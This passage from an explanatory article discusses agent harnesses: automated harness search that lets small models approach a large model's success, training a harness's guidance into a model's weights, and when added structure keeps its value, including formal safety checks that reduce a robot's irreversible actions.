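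Capable agents often end up building structure themselves. An agent called RAX explores practice scenes and then has to submit a fixed program that runs without the agent. On one task, RAX spent 17 minutes generating actions in its first successful attempt, while the finished program takes about 6 seconds. This is one answer to Brooks's concern about running costs, since the slow search happens only once.

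### Small models with adapted harnesses

If structure makes up for missing ability, it should let a cheap model do the work of an expensive one. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven routine jobs, including auditing attendance records, approving budgets and writing software tests. A large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read records of a small model's failures and rewrote the small model's harness. This search kept versions that scored better on separate examples, and each search had a budget of $20.

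On the budget task, the search removed unneeded tools, added a step-by-step plan and blocked the agent from sending the same message twice. The success rate of Gemma 4, a small model, rose from 75.0% to 98.3%. Gemini reached 97.3% in its ordinary harness and cost about 13 times as much per task. The table gives averages over all seven jobs.

| Model | Ordinary harness (%) | Adapted harness (%) | Cost per task in the last harness tested |
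|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4 | 80.2 | $0.071 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 26.9 | 74.8 | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5 | 25.0 | $0.099 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7 | Not tested | $1.735 |

Adaptation significantly improved performance in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and job, and in seven of them the small model caught up with Gemini. All three small models cost over 90% less to run than Gemini. The comparison somewhat favors the small models, because Gemini ran without a harness adapted to it.

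Yang and colleagues cite Sutton's essay as a reason to search for harnesses automatically. Their result does not fully support either side, because the harness contains detailed knowledge of how to do the job, as Brooks would expect, but a general search method produced it. The best harness also differed between models, so a company that switches to a new small model would have to repeat the search.

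### Training the harness into the model

A harness adds to the cost of every task, because the model has to read its instructions and tool descriptions each time. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, tried to transfer the benefit into the model's weights, using the following procedure:

1. An automatic search finds a specialised harness for one type of task.
2. The model being trained attempts practice tasks in a bare harness whose only tool is a shell.
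3. Before each action runs, a stronger model compares it with the guidance in the specialised harness and either accepts it or makes the smallest correction needed.
4. The researchers train the first model on the corrected records, then test it in the bare harness without the stronger model.

The table gives success rates for Qwen3.5-9B. The chemistry task was to work out which molecules could react to produce a given one.

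| Task | Bare harness (%) | Specialised harness (%) | Bare harness after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 31.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Using several apps | 26.8 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Chemistry | 12.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| Average | 23.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 |

Each test had at most 100 tasks or groups of tasks, so the small difference between the last two averages may be due to chance. More importantly, the model kept the benefit after the specialised harness was removed. It also read 27% to 87% fewer tokens per task.

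Habits such as checking a spreadsheet after saving it transferred well. Chemistry transferred less completely, probably because the specialised harness also supplied facts about reactions and a program that checked molecular notation.

The hand-over depended on knowledge of how to do the task, in a form the model could carry out with its own tools. A strong teacher alone was not enough. When Ye and colleagues trained the model directly on a stronger model's chemistry solutions, its score stayed at 12%. Training it on solutions that the stronger model produced inside the specialised harness lowered the score to 3%, because the trained model kept calling tools it no longer had. Corrections from a reviewer who knew the answers raised the score to 15%, while corrections based on the harness raised it to 30%.

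### Where should structure keep its value?

The weakest models do not always gain the most from added structure, apparently because a model needs some ability before it can use the help. Ministral was the weakest of the three small models and gained the least from adapted harnesses, improving by 15.5 points against Gemma's 48.8. On two jobs, it scored zero both before and after adaptation.

Strong models can still benefit from a harness. The chemistry harness, which the search had developed for the 9-billion-parameter model, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50% to 66%. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only one point. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, suggest that structure mainly fills gaps in weak models on short tasks, but helps strong models finish long ones. If the same harness helped several generations of models equally on short, familiar tasks, that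 would count against the idea that it makes up for missing ability.

Structure should also last longer when the task stays the same. Yang and colleagues varied how many different workflows a job contained, and success with adapted harnesses fell from 89.1% in the most uniform version to 68.0% in the most varied. Those tests measured variety at one time, so they are weaker evidence about whether a harness stays useful for years. If a newer model in a plain harness matched the adapted system on an unchanged job at the same cost, that would show that a stable task is not enough to keep structure from being overtaken.

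Scarce data is another reason to build knowledge in, especially for robots, where each trial takes time and can cause damage. But an agent that has already learned from large amounts of text and code may need few trials. Without demonstrations, RAX increased its success at plugging in a simulated charger from 26% after four practice episodes to 94% after eight, which weakens the case for hand-written programs on that task. On another task, hanging up mugs, its score stayed between 33% and 39% however much it practised. To undermine the argument from scarce data more generally, a learner without task-specific structure would have to match a structured one on many real tasks with the same small number of trials.

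A high average success rate is not enough when mistakes can do serious harm. Li and colleagues describe NeSyRo, a system that checks a robot's program against formal rules and looks for missing information before the robot acts. On a real arm, it succeeded in 57.5% of attempts and took 7 irreversible actions, while an earlier method without these checks succeeded in 10.6% and took 53 such actions. A learner could make the checks unnecessary if it made as few irreversible mistakes without them, both in training and in use. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a mistake happens less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 attempts in a row without one.
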